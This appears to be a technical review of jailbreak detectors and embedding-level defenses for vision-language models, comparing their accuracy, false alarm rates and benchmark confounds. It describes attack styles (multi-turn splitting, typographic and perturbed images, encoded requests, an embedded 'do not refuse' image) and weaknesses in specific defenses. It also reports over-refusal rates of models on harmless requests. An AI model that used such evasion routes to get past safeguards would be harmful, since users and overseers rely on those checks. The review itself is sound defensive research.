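| Detector | Representation | AUROC | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM, retrained | CLIP embeddings | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with a second autoencoder for attacks | CLIP embeddings | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
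| Contrastive, Mahalanobis | LLaVA-1.6 hidden state | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| Contrastive, nearest neighbor | LLaVA-1.6 hidden state | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Contrastive, Mahalanobis | Qwen2.5-VL hidden state | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| Contrastive, nearest neighbor | Qwen2.5-VL hidden state | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| Contrastive, Mahalanobis | InternVL3 hidden state | 0.962 | 95.2% | 17.0% |
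| Contrastive, nearest neighbor | InternVL3 hidden state | 0.930 | 97.0% | 21.6% |

Adding attacks to the training data helped JailDAM even though the embeddings stayed the same. The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain, because Hua and colleagues appear to have trained the autoencoders in this comparison directly on CLIP embeddings, without JailDAM's concept list. Two classifiers that used FLAVA embeddings reached AUROCs of only 0.60 and 0.62, which supports the view that the earlier test was easy. The earlier test used different detectors, though, so some of the difference in AUROC may come from the method.

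The detectors have high false positive rates despite their high AUROCs because the developer has to choose a threshold without seeing the test data. Hua and colleagues chose theirs using examples held out from the training set, and it was too low for the new benign sources. The false positive rate also varied between runs. The nearest-neighbor detector on LLaVA averaged 10.1%, but its best run had 1.7%. Hua and colleagues attribute the variation to training a network with about a million parameters on only 2,000 examples.

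They suggest that a developer could set a stricter threshold to keep false positives below 1%, but a later experiment casts doubt on this. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) retrained the nearest-neighbor version on other data and compared it with their own detector, choosing thresholds that flagged at most 0.1% of benign validation inputs. With the model Phi-3.5, the retrained detector still flagged about 32% of benign text inputs and 9% of benign images in the test set, so a threshold that flags few benign inputs in one dataset can flag many in another.

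The benchmark is also less balanced for images than for text. All its benign images are VizWiz photos, while its attack images are perturbed or typographic, so a detector could still separate them by style alone. Hua and colleagues report only combined figures for text and images, so we can't tell how much the difference in style improved detection.

### Attacks that are not outliers

The contrastive detectors failed on attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation, so that each message looks innocent. Hua and colleagues report an accuracy of 11.2% on 100 of these attacks when the training data contained none. Adding 5 to 10 examples to the training data greatly improved detection, and performance on the original test set remained steady.

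The quick recovery helps a developer who learns of a new attack soon after it appears. But the initial failure is a problem for outlier detection in general. Hua and colleagues explain that these attacks lie close to benign inputs, so a one-class detector would miss them too. Image attacks such as the banana that stands in for a bomb could also lie close to benign inputs.

### Detectors that use the model's own safety signals

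*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) converts the last prompt token's hidden state at each layer into scores for every word in the vocabulary. It then measures how closely those scores match a list of refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and adds up the similarity over the layers where harmful and harmless examples differ most. A high total suggests that the model's internal state tends toward refusal, even if the model ends up answering. The method is not strictly an outlier detector, because it has no collection of normal examples to compare inputs against.

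On LLaVA, HiddenDetect's AUROC was 0.997 for MM-SafetyBench, 0.976 for FigTxt, and 0.846 for FigImg, which appears to be the typographic image version of FigTxt. Jiang and colleagues also found that refusal signals were weaker in jailbreaks than in direct requests and peaked at later layers, especially when the jailbreak included a generated image. This may explain why the harmful requests in FigImg were harder to detect than those in FigTxt.

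Other researchers got less consistent results with HiddenDetect. Nian and colleagues measured 0.827 on MM-SafetyBench with a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. In Hua and colleagues' benchmark, HiddenDetect reached 0.901 on LLaVA, but 0.799 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.759 on InternVL3. The choice of benign inputs, the choice of layers and differences between models probably explain some of this variation.

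*Learning to Detect* combines safety signals with outlier detection. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, train a linear classifier at each layer to estimate the probability that the input is unsafe. An autoencoder then learns the pattern of these probabilities across layers for safe inputs, and its reconstruction error is the score. (Two preprint entries have this title, but they are the same study.)

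The training data contain harmful requests but no jailbreaks. Liang and colleagues trained the classifiers on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe questions, and generated the images for both kinds with the same image model. This is a good precaution because the classifiers can't separate the two groups by whether their images are photographs or synthetic.

The test set lacked that control. Its 400 benign inputs came from SEED-Bench, while most of its attacks came from requests in MM-SafetyBench. Every AUROC was at least 0.9997 across five attack methods and three models. When Liang and colleagues took the benign inputs from MM-Vet v2 instead, each model's average AUROC fell to between 0.968 and 0.982, and the lowest single result was 0.891. These results are still strong and better than JailDAM's after its change of benign data, but MM-Vet v2 is another general benchmark and may be a milder change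 than medical images.

The threshold again transferred less well than the ranking. Liang and colleagues set it at the 90th percentile of scores on a separate benign dataset, which would flag about 10% of similar inputs. For LLaVA the threshold was 0.075, but the MM-Vet v2 inputs averaged 0.107. The average was also above the threshold for the other two models. The false positive rate was therefore probably higher than 10%, though the exact rate can't be determined from averages, which a few extreme scores can raise.

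### Typographic images

The Mahalanobis detector has an AUROC of 0.996 on FigStep, whose typographic images are outliers relative to MM-Vet, at least in LLaVA's hidden states and FLAVA's embeddings. But an image of a heading and a blank numbered list would be unusual among MM-Vet images whether the list was about making a weapon or baking bread.

HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal instead of measuring distance from MM-Vet. In Nian and colleagues' test, which used much the same attacks and benign data, its AUROC on FigStep was only 0.577 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.862 with the 13-billion-parameter one. LLaVA's hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about whether a typographic request is harmful, but less than the distance-based results suggest. The rest of the distance-based detectors' success probably comes from the style of the inputs.

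SALLIE, Azov and colleagues' detector, has a similar limitation. It finds the training examples nearest to the last token's hidden state, computes the share that are malicious, and averages this share over several layers. On visual inputs to Phi-3.5, it reached an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1 with no false positives. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught. The visual jailbreaks came from FigStep, and some of the other visual attacks were malicious instructions that Azov and colleagues rendered as images of text. The benign images came from visual question-answering benchmarks.

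With Gemma-4-E2B, which Azov and colleagues had not used to choose most of the detector's settings, the detector's F1 was 0.98 on visual inputs and 0.79 on text. The text test included benign counterparts to some of the attacks, which makes style less useful for spotting attacks. The difference could have other causes, but it is what one would expect if attacks were easier to spot by style in the visual test.

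At the connector output, a harmful list and a harmless list in the same layout would differ mainly in the visual tokens that cover the words. A detector would have to respond to the meaning of the words to separate the lists, which is a task more for a content filter than for an outlier detector.

### Perturbed images and other attacks

Results on perturbed images have a different confound. Liang and colleagues report AUROCs of at least 0.99 for detecting VAJM, the perturbation attack by Qi and colleagues, on all three models and with both benign datasets. In this attack, the user typically types the harmful request, and the perturbed image causes the model to comply. A detector that reads the last prompt token has access to the typed request, so it could be recognizing the harmful words without detecting anything unusual about the image.

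Detectors that do not use hidden states did much worse on the same attack. MirrorCheck, which uses captions the model writes for the image, had an AUROC of 0.93 on LLaVA but 0.36 on Qwen2.5-VL. CIDER, which looks for mismatches between the image and the text, had an AUROC of 0.35 on LLaVA and 0.84 on Qwen2.5-VL. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tended to rank attacks as more normal than benign inputs. These failures show that the easy separation in hidden states may not come from the image, but they don't rule out a detector at the connector, because neither method measures distance there.

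Another attack, MML, encrypts a harmful request and has the model decrypt it from the image and text. In Liang and colleagues' test on LLaVA, MML inputs all had reconstruction errors between 0.443 and 0.536, while those of benign MM-Vet v2 inputs ranged from 0 to 0.747. Hundreds of different harmful requests thus received nearly the same score, which suggests that the detector was responding more to the attacks' shared wrapper than to the requests. An attacker who changed the wrapper might get a very different score.

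The high AUROCs for pictures of harmful objects on MM-SafetyBench also come from tests that took their benign images from other sources. When the image is blank or irrelevant, the harmful content is in the typed text, which a connector-level detector has no access to.

### Audio

The studies above tested only text and images. The closest work on other modalities is OMNIGUARD, by Verma and colleagues (2025), which Azov and colleagues describe as building small safety classifiers from representations that align across languages and modalities. These classifiers learn to recognize harmful content, so even if they worked on spoken requests, that would not show that harmful recordings are outliers. A different system with the same name, by Zhu and colleagues, is a separate guard model that reasons about an input before judging it, which is even less like a detector that scores distance.

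An audio test would need to separate the content of a recording from how it sounds. If all the attacks used synthetic speech and all the benign inputs were recordings of people, a detector could do well just by recognizing synthetic speech.

### A fair test at the connector output

A fair test would start by matching each attack image with similar benign ones. For each typographic attack, the benign set would include a harmless request in the same font and layout. For each perturbed photo, it would include the original and a copy with random noise of the same strength, to check whether the detector simply flags any grainy photo. Pictures of harmful objects would need harmless counterparts from the same camera or image generator.

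The perturbed images would also have to be independent. Pairing one optimized image with 400 requests would test a connector-level detector on only one attack. Researchers would need many images, optimized from different photos and starting points, and would have to keep all versions of a photo in the same set, either training or test.

The benign test images should include domains that are missing from the reference distribution, such as medical scans, receipts, handwriting and screenshots. Researchers should fix the threshold before testing and report the false positive rate for each domain, because a detector could flag most X-rays and still have a low average rate. They should also hold out entire families of attack during development. Testing on a few held-out FigStep images after training on others would show only that the detector recognizes FigStep.

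Running the same formula on the separate CLIP model, the target's own encoder, the connector output and a middle layer would also help. Simple baselines, such as a classifier that uses only color statistics, would show whether style alone is enough to separate jailbreak images from benign ones. If such a baseline did nearly as well as the detector, the benign images would need to match the jailbreak images more closely in style.

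Finally, the researchers should record which attacks work on the undefended model. Hua and colleagues noticed that their target model refused many requests with perturbed images, so a detector that missed those inputs would have let little harm through. Reporting detection rates separately for successful attacks would show how much the detector adds to the model's own refusals, before any test against attackers who know about the detector.

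## What false alarms cost

Most images people send to a chatbot are harmless, so a detector with a seemingly low false positive rate can still flag many more harmless images than attacks.

### One attack in a thousand requests

In Hua and colleagues' benchmark, the contrastive Mahalanobis detector on LLaVA-1.6 caught 97.2% of attacks and flagged 15.2% of benign inputs. Suppose a service with an equally good detector receives a million requests with images, and one in a thousand is an attack. The real share is unknown and surely differs between services. The detector would catch 972 of the 1,000 attacks and raise about 152,000 false alarms, so only 0.6% of the flagged requests would be attacks.

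In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests are attacks, and the detector catches a share $T$ of them with a false positive rate of $F$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1 - \pi) F}$$

A stricter threshold lowers $F$, but usually lowers $T$ as well. With $F$ at 1%, the service would still get 9,990 false alarms, so only about 9% of flags would be right even if the detector caught every attack. For half of the flags to be right, $F$ has to be about as small as the share of attacks, which here is 0.1%.

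A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at thresholds this strict. Liang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on LLaVA against UMK, an attack that combines a perturbed image with an optimized text prefix. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.931 but caught only 12% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Their own detector caught at least 99.8% of every type of attack at the same false positive rate. However, the test had only 400 benign inputs, so a 1% rate means four false alarms, and the test is too small to show whether a detector would reach 0.1%.

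### Setting the threshold from benign scores

Developers often set the threshold from benign scores alone, since they don't know how future attacks will score. Liang and colleagues set theirs at the 90th percentile of scores on about 200 benign questions with images from a dataset called MOAT. If a service's users sent similar inputs, the detector would raise about 100,000 false alarms per million requests.

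The false-alarm rate was quite different on other images. On SEED-Bench, the detector flagged about 2.5% of benign inputs with LLaVA, 3% with Qwen2.5-VL and 1% with CogVLM. These rates can be calculated from the published F1 scores because every attack scored above the threshold. For all three models, benign inputs from MM-Vet v2 scored higher on average than the threshold needed to avoid flagging anything in MOAT.

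A *conformal* threshold adds a guarantee to the percentile method. The developer picks a target rate $\alpha$ and scores $n$ benign images that played no part in fitting the detector. After sorting the scores from lowest to highest, the developer uses the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n + 1)(1 - \alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the next benign image comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n + 1$ places in the combined ranking. The detector flags the image only if its score is above the threshold, and the chance of that is at most $\alpha$. This holds for any scoring formula, however bad, and it doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve. With 200 images and a target of 1%, $k$ is 199, so the threshold is the second-highest score. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 images.

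The guarantee holds only on average over the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. With one sample of 200 and a target of 1%, the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many attacks the detector catches.

The guaranteed false alarm rate is also an average over kinds of images. Suppose 1% of the calibration images are medical scans, and the detector flags half of the scans but only 0.5% of everything else. The overall rate is then about 1%, as guaranteed. If a hospital starts using the service and scans grow to 20% of the traffic, the rate rises to about 10%. The guarantee no longer applies because the mix of images differs from the calibration mix.

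The developer could bring the false positive rate for scans down to the target by calibrating a separate threshold for them. But the system would then need a reliable way to recognize scans, and the looser threshold would let through more attacks that look like scans.

### Whose images look unusual

People whose images are rare in the reference distribution would probably get more than their share of false alarms. The best evidence is that JailDAM gave harmless questions about medical scans a slightly higher average error than jailbreaks. Photos taken by blind people are also likely to cause false alarms, because they are often blurred or badly framed. Hua and colleagues' benchmark included such photos, but its combined figures don't show how many of the false alarms came from them.

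There are reasons to expect more false alarms for other groups, but no published test appears to report their false positive rates separately. Scientific figures have thin lines and large blank areas, which make them look more like typographic attacks than like holiday photos. A page of Thai or Arabic would stand out if the developer had collected reference images mainly from English-language websites. Cheap cameras add grain and compression artifacts, which a detector sensitive enough to catch faint perturbations might also flag.

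If false alarms were spread evenly at a rate of 1%, someone who sent 20 images a day would get a false alarm about every five days. A radiologist who sent 20 scans a day to the detector in the hospital example would get ten a day. Some users also lose more from each refusal. If the chatbot refuses to describe a medicine label, a sighted person can read it, but a blind person may have no other quick way to find out what it says.

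### How often models already refuse harmless requests

A detector's false alarms would add to the model's own refusals, which are rare for many harmless images. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) gave 18 models pictures of written instructions with the prompt "Describe the image." They used 1,200 harmful instructions, such as how to make a bomb, and a benign version of each, such as how to make a cake. With benign text, 17 models refused less than 2% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout refused 12.7% of the time. With harmful text, refusal rates ranged from 2.8% for GPT-5 and Pixtral-12B to 70.4% for GPT-4.1.

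The harmful and benign pictures share a layout, so an outlier detector would probably flag both or neither. If it flagged both and the system refused every flagged image, the detector would cause nearly all refusals of benign text.

Ren and colleagues count a model's refusal to describe a picture of harmful text as over-refusal, because describing an instruction is different from carrying it out. This is debatable, since a description can repeat the harmful content. They prefer a "safe completion", in which the model describes the picture and warns about the text without giving operational details. The best model, GPT-5-Nano, did this only 12.9% of the time. Their refusal rates also seem to include safe completions, since their human baseline scores 100% for both. Most of the responses behind GPT-5-Nano's 14.5% refusal rate may therefore have been helpful answers, while almost none of GPT-4.1's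 refusals were.

Attempts to make a model more cautious can raise refusals sharply. MOSSBench is a set of 300 harmless image requests that look dangerous. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL refused 40.3% of them when the system prompt included a safety instruction. Even so, the instruction did not reliably stop harmful requests. The refusal rate would presumably be lower for everyday images, because MOSSBench's requests tend to provoke refusals.

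### What to do with a flagged image

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the system does next.

| Response | If the flag is right | Added delay | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Stops the attack | None | The user gets no answer |
| Answer from a caption | Stops many attacks | About one more model call | The answer may miss visual details |
| Run a slower check | Depends on the second check | 0.25 to 21 seconds in Liang and colleagues' tests | Usually only the wait |
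| Log the request | The attack goes through | None | A reviewer may see a private image |

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, over 90% of the flags in the example are wrong, which makes automatic refusal hard to justify.

A slower check needs to run only on the flagged requests. JailGuard, which has the model answer eight altered versions of each input, took about 15 seconds per input with LLaVA in Liang and colleagues' test. Running it on the roughly 153,000 flagged requests in the example would take about 650 hours on one GPU, compared with 4,200 hours for all million requests. But a slower check can be less accurate. At a false positive rate of 1%, JailGuard caught only 11% of attacks on LLaVA, while Liang and colleagues' own detector caught nearly all of them and took a quarter of a second per input.

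A second check with a 1% false positive rate would reduce the 152,000 false alarms to about 1,500 if it made its mistakes independently of the first. Two checks that look for unusual images would tend to make the same mistakes, so a second check that examines the meaning of the request and the answer should work better.

Logging doesn't protect anyone from the current attack, and reviewers in the example would have to read roughly 157 flagged requests for every attack they found. Logging is more useful as a trial, in which a developer can run the detector for a few weeks without blocking anything, review a sample of the flags, and see which users' images cause false alarms.

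### Answering from a caption

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced ECSO, a caption-based defense, in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*. The model first answers the request, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it judges the answer safe, the user receives it unchanged. Otherwise, the model captions the image, guided by the user's question, and answers again from the question and caption without the image.

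Gou and colleagues tested ECSO with LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench images that combine a generated picture with text. The share of harmless answers, averaged over eight categories of harm, rose from 48.8% to 86.4%. (The paper lists the starting average as 32.1%, but its figures for the eight categories average 48.8%, which matches the 37.6-point gain in its abstract.) Part of the gain comes from the final prompt, which asks for a harmless and ethical answer. On typographic images, ECSO reached 90.3%, compared with 81.9% for typed requests without an image. Gou and colleagues attribute this difference to the prompt's wording.

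"Eyes Closed, Safety On" also reports that its method, ECSO, keeps the model's performance on common benchmarks. This is unsurprising, because ECSO replaces an image with a caption only when the model's first answer looks harmful, and answers to harmless questions rarely do. If an embedding detector decided which images to caption, harmless but unusual images would be captioned much more often. A caption written to help answer the user's question could still include the expiry date on a medicine label, but it could easily omit a faint shadow on an X-ray.

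ECSO makes two model calls for a request with an image if the first answer looks safe and four if it doesn't. A system that captioned only the images an embedding detector flagged would make one call for an unflagged image and two for a flagged one, or about 1.15 on average in the example. It would also leave unflagged images unchanged, whereas restricting embeddings to a fixed codebook can reduce accuracy on every image.

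In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested ECSO on typed attacks that disguise harmful requests as code to complete or as formal logic. Without an image, ECSO had almost no effect. The code attack succeeded 83% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with or without the defense. When they attached an unrelated "decoy" image, ECSO reduced the rate to 10%. A blank canvas and an ordinary photo worked nearly as well.

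This is probably because their implementation of ECSO checks the model's answer only if the request includes an image, so the decoy switches the defense on. Without ECSO, the decoy lowered attack success by at most 9 points. Checking the answers to text-only requests might therefore give much the same protection without a decoy.

The decoy also made models refuse harmless requests. On 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, the five models refused between 3% and 22% without an image and between 20% and 79% with the decoy. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 3% to 62%. Adding ECSO raised these rates by at most 7 percentage points, so the image caused most of the extra refusals. Refusal rates also depended on the type of image. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 79% of the prompts with the standard decoy, which showed a typed sentence about a mountain landscape, and 62% with a blank canvas.

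An attacker who supplies the image can weaken the caption step, because text in the image can end up in the caption. Zhang, Guan and colleagues tried an image containing an instruction not to refuse. It raised the code attack's success rate against GPT-4o mini from 6% to 24%, still well below the 78% without a defense.

One way to reduce refusals of harmless requests is to attach the decoy only when a request looks encoded. With GPT-4.1 mini making that judgment, Flash-Lite refused 11% of harmless prompts, the same as without a decoy, compared with 77% when every request had one. GPT-4.1 mini recognized nearly all the code attacks, and their success rate against Flash-Lite fell from 89% to 10%. But it recognized only 12% to 16% of the formal-logic attacks, so their success rate fell only from 49% to 42%. A decoy on every request would have reduced it to 13%. A detector at the connector output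 couldn't make this judgment because it has no access to the typed request.

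## Moving image embeddings back toward text

ReGap pulls visual tokens toward text during the connector's training, and methods such as ShiftDC adjust hidden states in later layers. Other corrections change the input to the language model's first layer by replacing each visual token with a word's embedding, removing part of the token, or using a connector that can only produce mixtures of word embeddings.

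### Replacing each visual token with the nearest word

The swap replaces a visual token with the vocabulary embedding that has the highest cosine similarity to it, then passes that embedding to the language model. *ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) used the swap to test whether visual tokens bypass refusals because they are outliers relative to text embeddings.

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, and the table held "knife" at (0.6, 0.8) and "metal" at (1.5, 0). A visual token at (32, 24) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "knife" and 0.8 with "metal", so it becomes (0.6, 0.8). Another token at (24, 32) points in the same direction as "knife", so it also becomes (0.6, 0.8). The two tokens may have stood for a bread knife and a pocketknife, but the language model receives the same vector for both.

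Ding and colleagues measured unsafe answers before and after the swap. They used the 265 harmful requests in the test set of SPA-VL, a safety dataset of images and questions, and 100 requests from VLSafe.

| Model | SPA-VL, original | SPA-VL, swapped | VLSafe, original | VLSafe, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.0% | 39.2% | 78% | 40% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.8% | 24.9% | 61% | 41% |
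| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 46.8% | 35.1% | 77% | 47% |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 27.5% | 21.5% | 15% | 7% |

The paper's main text reports a 7% reduction in unsafe answers for LLaVA-1.5-7B on SPA-VL. This is a drop of 7 percentage points, or 15% of the starting rate, from 122 unsafe answers to 104. The larger LLaVA improved by 16 points.

The VLSafe results are better evidence that the position of the embeddings matters. Blank images weaken LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusals on these requests nearly as much as photos do, so losing the picture's content should not make the model much safer. But the swap nearly halved its unsafe rate.

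Even so, 40% is far above the 1.9% that Liu, Shang and colleagues measured with no image, although the two studies may have judged answers differently. One possible reason for the gap is that hundreds of swapped tokens in a row make very strange text. The tokens for a picture of knives included "weapons" many times, mixed with fragments such as "Holz" and "ins". Each vector is an exact row of the embedding table, but the sequence hardly resembles the requests used to train the model to refuse.

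The swap also changes both the length and the direction of the embedding. An embedding of length 40 becomes one of length about 1, which the early layers can alter much more easily. Shortening the embeddings without changing their direction would show how much of the benefit comes from length, and swapping in random words would show whether the choice of word matters.

Ding and colleagues think it does, because offensive images turn into harmful words that the model then recognizes. Another of their results casts some doubt on this: when they chose the nearest row by straight-line distance, the words were less relevant to the picture, but the unsafe rate on SPA-VL still fell by a reported 8%. Straight-line distance can pick a worse word. In the example, the token at (32, 24) becomes "metal" because it is 38.8 away from "metal" and 39.0 away from "knife". When visual tokens are this long,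 the measure favors long rows over rows that point the right way.

The swap discards most of the picture. Choosing one of 32,000 words for each of 576 tokens leaves at most about 8,600 bits, or roughly one kilobyte, for the whole image. One word rarely captures everything a visual token encodes, and the nearest word usually isn't the object's name.

*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that, with the encoder and the language model frozen, visual representations came to match the model's language features only gradually, in the middle and late layers. This suggests that the input is a bad place to choose a word to replace an image embedding. Ding and colleagues' comparison covers only unsafe answers, so it doesn't show how well the model could still answer ordinary questions about images after this replacement.

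They built a defense called ETA, which leaves the embeddings unchanged rather than using the swap. ETA uses CLIP to compare the image with a sentence that lists kinds of unsafe content, and a reward model to score the model's first answer. If both the image and the answer look unsafe, the model starts a new answer with a phrase such as "As an AI assistant," and the system picks the best of several candidates for each sentence. ETA cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on SPA-VL from 46.0% to 17.0%. Accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, hardly changed (58.20% to 58.15%).

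### Projecting onto the main directions of variation

A projection keeps an embedding's components along a chosen set of directions and sets the rest to zero. *EigenShield* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) chooses these directions based on how clean embeddings vary. For images, the method therefore moves an embedding back toward ordinary image embeddings, which may still be far from text embeddings.

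They start with the covariance matrix of the clean embeddings and compute its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary without correlation. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue, the variance along that direction. Random matrix theory predicts how large the eigenvalues would get if the embeddings were pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. For $n$ examples with $p$ dimensions, the upper limit is about

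$$\lambda_+ = \sigma^2\left(1 + \sqrt{p/n}\right)^2$$

EigenShield treats directions above the limit as signal and the rest as noise.

A stability test then narrows down the signal directions. For each one, a small generative network tries to reconstruct image features from the component along that direction alone. Darabi and colleagues repeat this on ten splits of the data, and a direction scores well if the quality of the reconstruction varies little between splits. They accept the best-scoring 75% of directions and call these "causal", though they note that they have not tested causation by intervening on anything. The filter itself is

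$$z' = E E^\top z$$

where the columns of $E$ are the kept directions and $z$ is what they call the input embedding of the image. That could mean the vectors before or after the connector.

Suppose the filter keeps only the first of two directions. It turns an ordinary embedding at (3, 0.2) into (3, 0), which loses a little detail. If an attack adds (0, 1), the embedding moves to (3, 1.2), and the filter returns it to (3, 0), removing the attack completely. If the attack instead adds (0.8, 0.6), which has the same length, the filtered embedding is (3.8, 0), and 80% of the attack's length remains.

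On LLaVA-1.5-7B, EigenShield lowered the attack success rate from 81.6% to 19.2% and added about 14 milliseconds to a 452-millisecond response time. The best competing defense, CIDER, lowered the success rate to 24.7%. The test paired perturbed images with text prompts that invite toxic continuations, so an attack counted as successful if the model produced toxic text, whether or not it answered a harmful request.

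Blurring the image lowered attack success to 39.0%, which suggests that much of the drop came from disturbing a fragile perturbation. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier version of the paper, *EigenShield* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2025), includes three other models on which blurring increased attack success, in some cases only slightly, and EigenShield still lowered it by 13 to 19 points on each.

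Neither version reports accuracy on ordinary questions about images, which is a serious omission. The results for "clean" images are again rates of toxic or harmful output. A filter that erased the image or reduced the model's answers to gibberish could do well by this measure, because Google's Perspective API, which judged the answers, rates toxicity and not usefulness. The 2026 version says that filtering leaves harmless content intact, but warns that too much filtering could hurt performance on unusual harmless inputs.

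The two versions also report attack success rates that are hard to reconcile. Both describe a test that pairs clean images with adversarial text from RealToxicityPrompts. In the 2025 version, attacks on the undefended LLaVA succeed 1.1% of the time. The 2026 version reports that EigenShield lowered the rate by 63.1 percentage points, which requires a starting rate of at least 63.1%. The text attacks may have differed.

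### Whether attacks lie outside the kept directions

EigenShield's mathematical guarantees assume much of what they are meant to prove. One theorem assumes that the adversarial directions vary too little to rise above the noise limit. Another assumes that the perturbation lies entirely outside the kept subspace, so projecting onto that subspace removes it by definition.

Darabi and colleagues argue that real perturbations come close to meeting these conditions, but they varied the overlap only in simulations. When the simulated attack was perpendicular to the kept subspace, filtering lowered its success rate from 80% to 5%. The success rate after filtering was 20% at an angle of 60 degrees, where half of the perturbation's length survives, and 45% at 30 degrees. The result on LLaVA looks most like the 60-degree case, although nothing shows that the simulated angles correspond to real attacks.

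An attack's changes to an embedding probably lie partly in the subspace that the filter keeps. The optimizer changes the embedding in whatever way most affects the answer, and a model trained to describe images probably responds most to the directions in which images ordinarily vary, which are the directions the filter keeps. Researchers could easily check this by subtracting the original photo's embedding from the perturbed photo's and computing how much of the difference lies in the kept subspace.

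The way EigenShield selects directions may also let attacks through. After the stability test, it uses the smallest eigenvalue among the accepted directions as a cutoff and treats every direction with a larger eigenvalue as signal. If three directions have eigenvalues of 9, 7 and 4, and only the middle one is unstable, the cutoff is 4 and the filter keeps the unstable direction. Both versions also describe decomposing each new input and comparing its eigenvalues with the cutoff. If the filter works that way, an attacker could make it keep a direction by making the image's embeddings vary strongly along that direction.

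When Darabi and colleagues raised the share of accepted directions from 50% to 90%, attack success generally fell on both LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. This also fits poorly with the idea that the filter works by discarding the attack, since keeping more directions should then have let more of it through. The researchers suggest that the extra directions increase the model's capacity.

Alternatively, the attack may lie mostly in the noise directions, which the filter discards at every setting, while the stability test removes only useful content. Or a heavily filtered image may act like the blank images that weaken LLaVA's refusals. Measuring accuracy at each setting would help distinguish these explanations. As the filter keeps more directions, attack success must eventually rise again, because keeping every direction, including noise, is the same as having no defense.

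In the 2026 version, Darabi and colleagues also report strong results against attacks they call adaptive, including a fall from 85.4% to 25.2% on LLaVA. The attacks are GCG, which optimizes a string of tokens to append to the prompt; TAP, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt; and AutoBreach, which relies on wordplay. All three are general text attacks that predate EigenShield. They adapt to the target model, but Darabi and colleagues describe no step that optimizes an attack through the projection, so the attacks are not adaptive in the usual sense of being designed around the defense. Darabi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot stop attacks aligned with the directions it keeps.

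### Building visual tokens out of words

A connector can also keep its outputs near text by construction. Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *AlignVLM*, present a connector called ALIGN that computes a weight $p_i$ for every row $e_i$ of the vocabulary table and outputs the weighted average

$$z = \sum_i p_i e_i, \qquad p_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

ALIGN makes each visual token a weighted average of rows in the text embedding table, so the token always lies in the table's convex hull, the set of all such averages. Hsu and colleagues' speech connector works similarly but mixes only 16 rows at a time, whereas ALIGN can use all 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary of its Llama 3 models.

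If "knife" is at (1, 0) and "bread" is at (0, 1), weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give (0.7, 0.3), a point on the line between them. No choice of weights gives (32, 24). The constraint limits length as well as direction, because an average is never longer than the longest vector in it.

*LangBridge* (2025) also represents images as combinations of word embeddings. It concludes from cosine similarities that ordinary connectors already place visual tokens within the text embedding space. But cosine similarity ignores length, and a typical LLaVA-1.5 visual token is almost certainly too long to lie inside the hull.

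The constraint did not make models worse at reading images. With the same language model and training data, ALIGN averaged 58.8 on nine document benchmarks, compared with 53.1 for an ordinary connector. In a comparison using less training data, it also averaged 56.9 on five general image benchmarks, against 53.6. But Masry and colleagues trained the language model along with the connector, so the language model could learn to read these mixtures. The results don't show that a model trained only on text would understand them, or that it would refuse harmful requests encoded in them.

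ALIGN also holds up well against random noise. When Masry and colleagues added noise to the image encoder's outputs before they reached the connector, the average document score fell from 53.1 to 27.5 with the ordinary connector, but only from 58.8 to 57.1 with ALIGN. The noise moved ALIGN's outputs an average cosine distance of 0.004 from the originals, compared with 0.394 for the ordinary connector.

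A perturbation attack is a much harder test than random noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 in each of 1,024 dimensions, which gives it a total length of about 96, but it typically moves the encoder's output by only about 3 along any one direction. An attacker who could put the whole length into one chosen direction would move the output 32 times as far along it. An image can't move the output freely in every direction, so the real advantage is probably smaller. But ALIGN's weights change smoothly with the encoder's output, so an attacker with access to the model can compute how to steer them.

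### Inside the hull but unlike any text

The average of many word embeddings can lie inside the hull without resembling any of them. For example, if 100 word embeddings have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another, their average has a length of 0.1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each word. Its distance from each word is 0.995, almost the same as the origin's distance of 1. A text prompt never gives the language model such a vector, because each text position holds one row of the embedding table. Refusals learned from single rows may not carry over to such an average.

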